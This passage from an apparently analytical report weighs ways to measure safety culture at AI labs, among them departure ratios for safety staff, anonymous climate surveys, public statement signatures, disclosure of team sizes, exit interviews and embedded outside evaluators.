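End dates are easy to manipulate as well. If someone stops work in November, a lab can improve that year's figures by keeping them on the payroll as an adviser until January. Labs could also record a forced departure as a resignation, or the reverse, so the auditor should publish the total number of departures along with the number of each type.

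The indicator would even improve if conditions worsened only for other technical staff and more of them left. If 20% of safety staff and 20% of other technical staff left, the indicator would be 1, the same as at a lab where 5% of each group left. Publishing both leaving rates along with the ratio would solve this problem.

### Alternatives to counting departures

An anonymous survey of safety climate would measure what staff think more directly than records of who left. An outside body could put the same questions to every lab each year and report the answers of safety staff separately, as long as the groups were large enough to protect individuals. The survey could ask whether people had raised a concern in the past year, whether they felt safe doing so, and what happened next.

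The survey's main weakness is that frightened or cynical staff may not answer. If 60% of staff reply and 80% of them say they can speak up, the true figure for all staff could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. No one could tell from the survey whether the lab had met the institute's 70% benchmark. Employees with valuable shares might also give flattering answers if they expected the results to become public.

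Public signatures are a poor substitute for a survey. In October 2025, campaigners published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current staff who had signed at Anthropic, five at DeepMind, four at OpenAI and none at Meta. No corporate leader at the first three had signed, so these employees probably took a bigger risk than those who signed the July 2026 letter alongside their bosses. But the numbers are so small that a few conversations between colleagues could have changed the order.

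Disclosing the size of safety teams would take much less work than running a survey. In its 2026 questionnaire, the institute asked companies roughly how many technical staff worked on each safety team. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but not their size. If each lab published how many safety staff it had at the start of the year, and how many it hired, transferred and lost, outsiders could calculate attrition without career profiles. They would still not know why people left, and a large team may have little influence.

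Interviews with people who have left could supply those reasons. An outside organisation could approach everyone who leaves a safety team, including the many who say nothing in public. It could wait perhaps six months, until they have less need to please their old manager. It would have to publish only combined results, since colleagues could easily recognise one person's story. Labs would also have to release former staff from any confidentiality terms that prevented them from answering. OpenAI told the institute that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, though not reports to regulators.

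Embedded evaluators work inside a lab but for another organisation, so they can see decisions that no survey or interview would reveal. They could find out whether the person who approved a launch had received a test result and read it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

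Such evaluators are few, still depend on the lab for access, and may come to share the assumptions of the people they work beside. OpenAI told the institute that METR had not directly evaluated its GPT-5.5 model, partly because METR lacked the capacity and partly because the two were already working on a longer-term assessment.

Evaluators could also help determine whether departures track safety culture. Climate varies between teams in the same company, so a study could treat each team, rather than each lab, as a data point. Evaluators could rate how teams handle risk without seeing their departure rates, and an analyst could then compare the two. The analyst would need about 85 teams for a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and about 350 if it were 0.15, as the evidence from nurses suggests.
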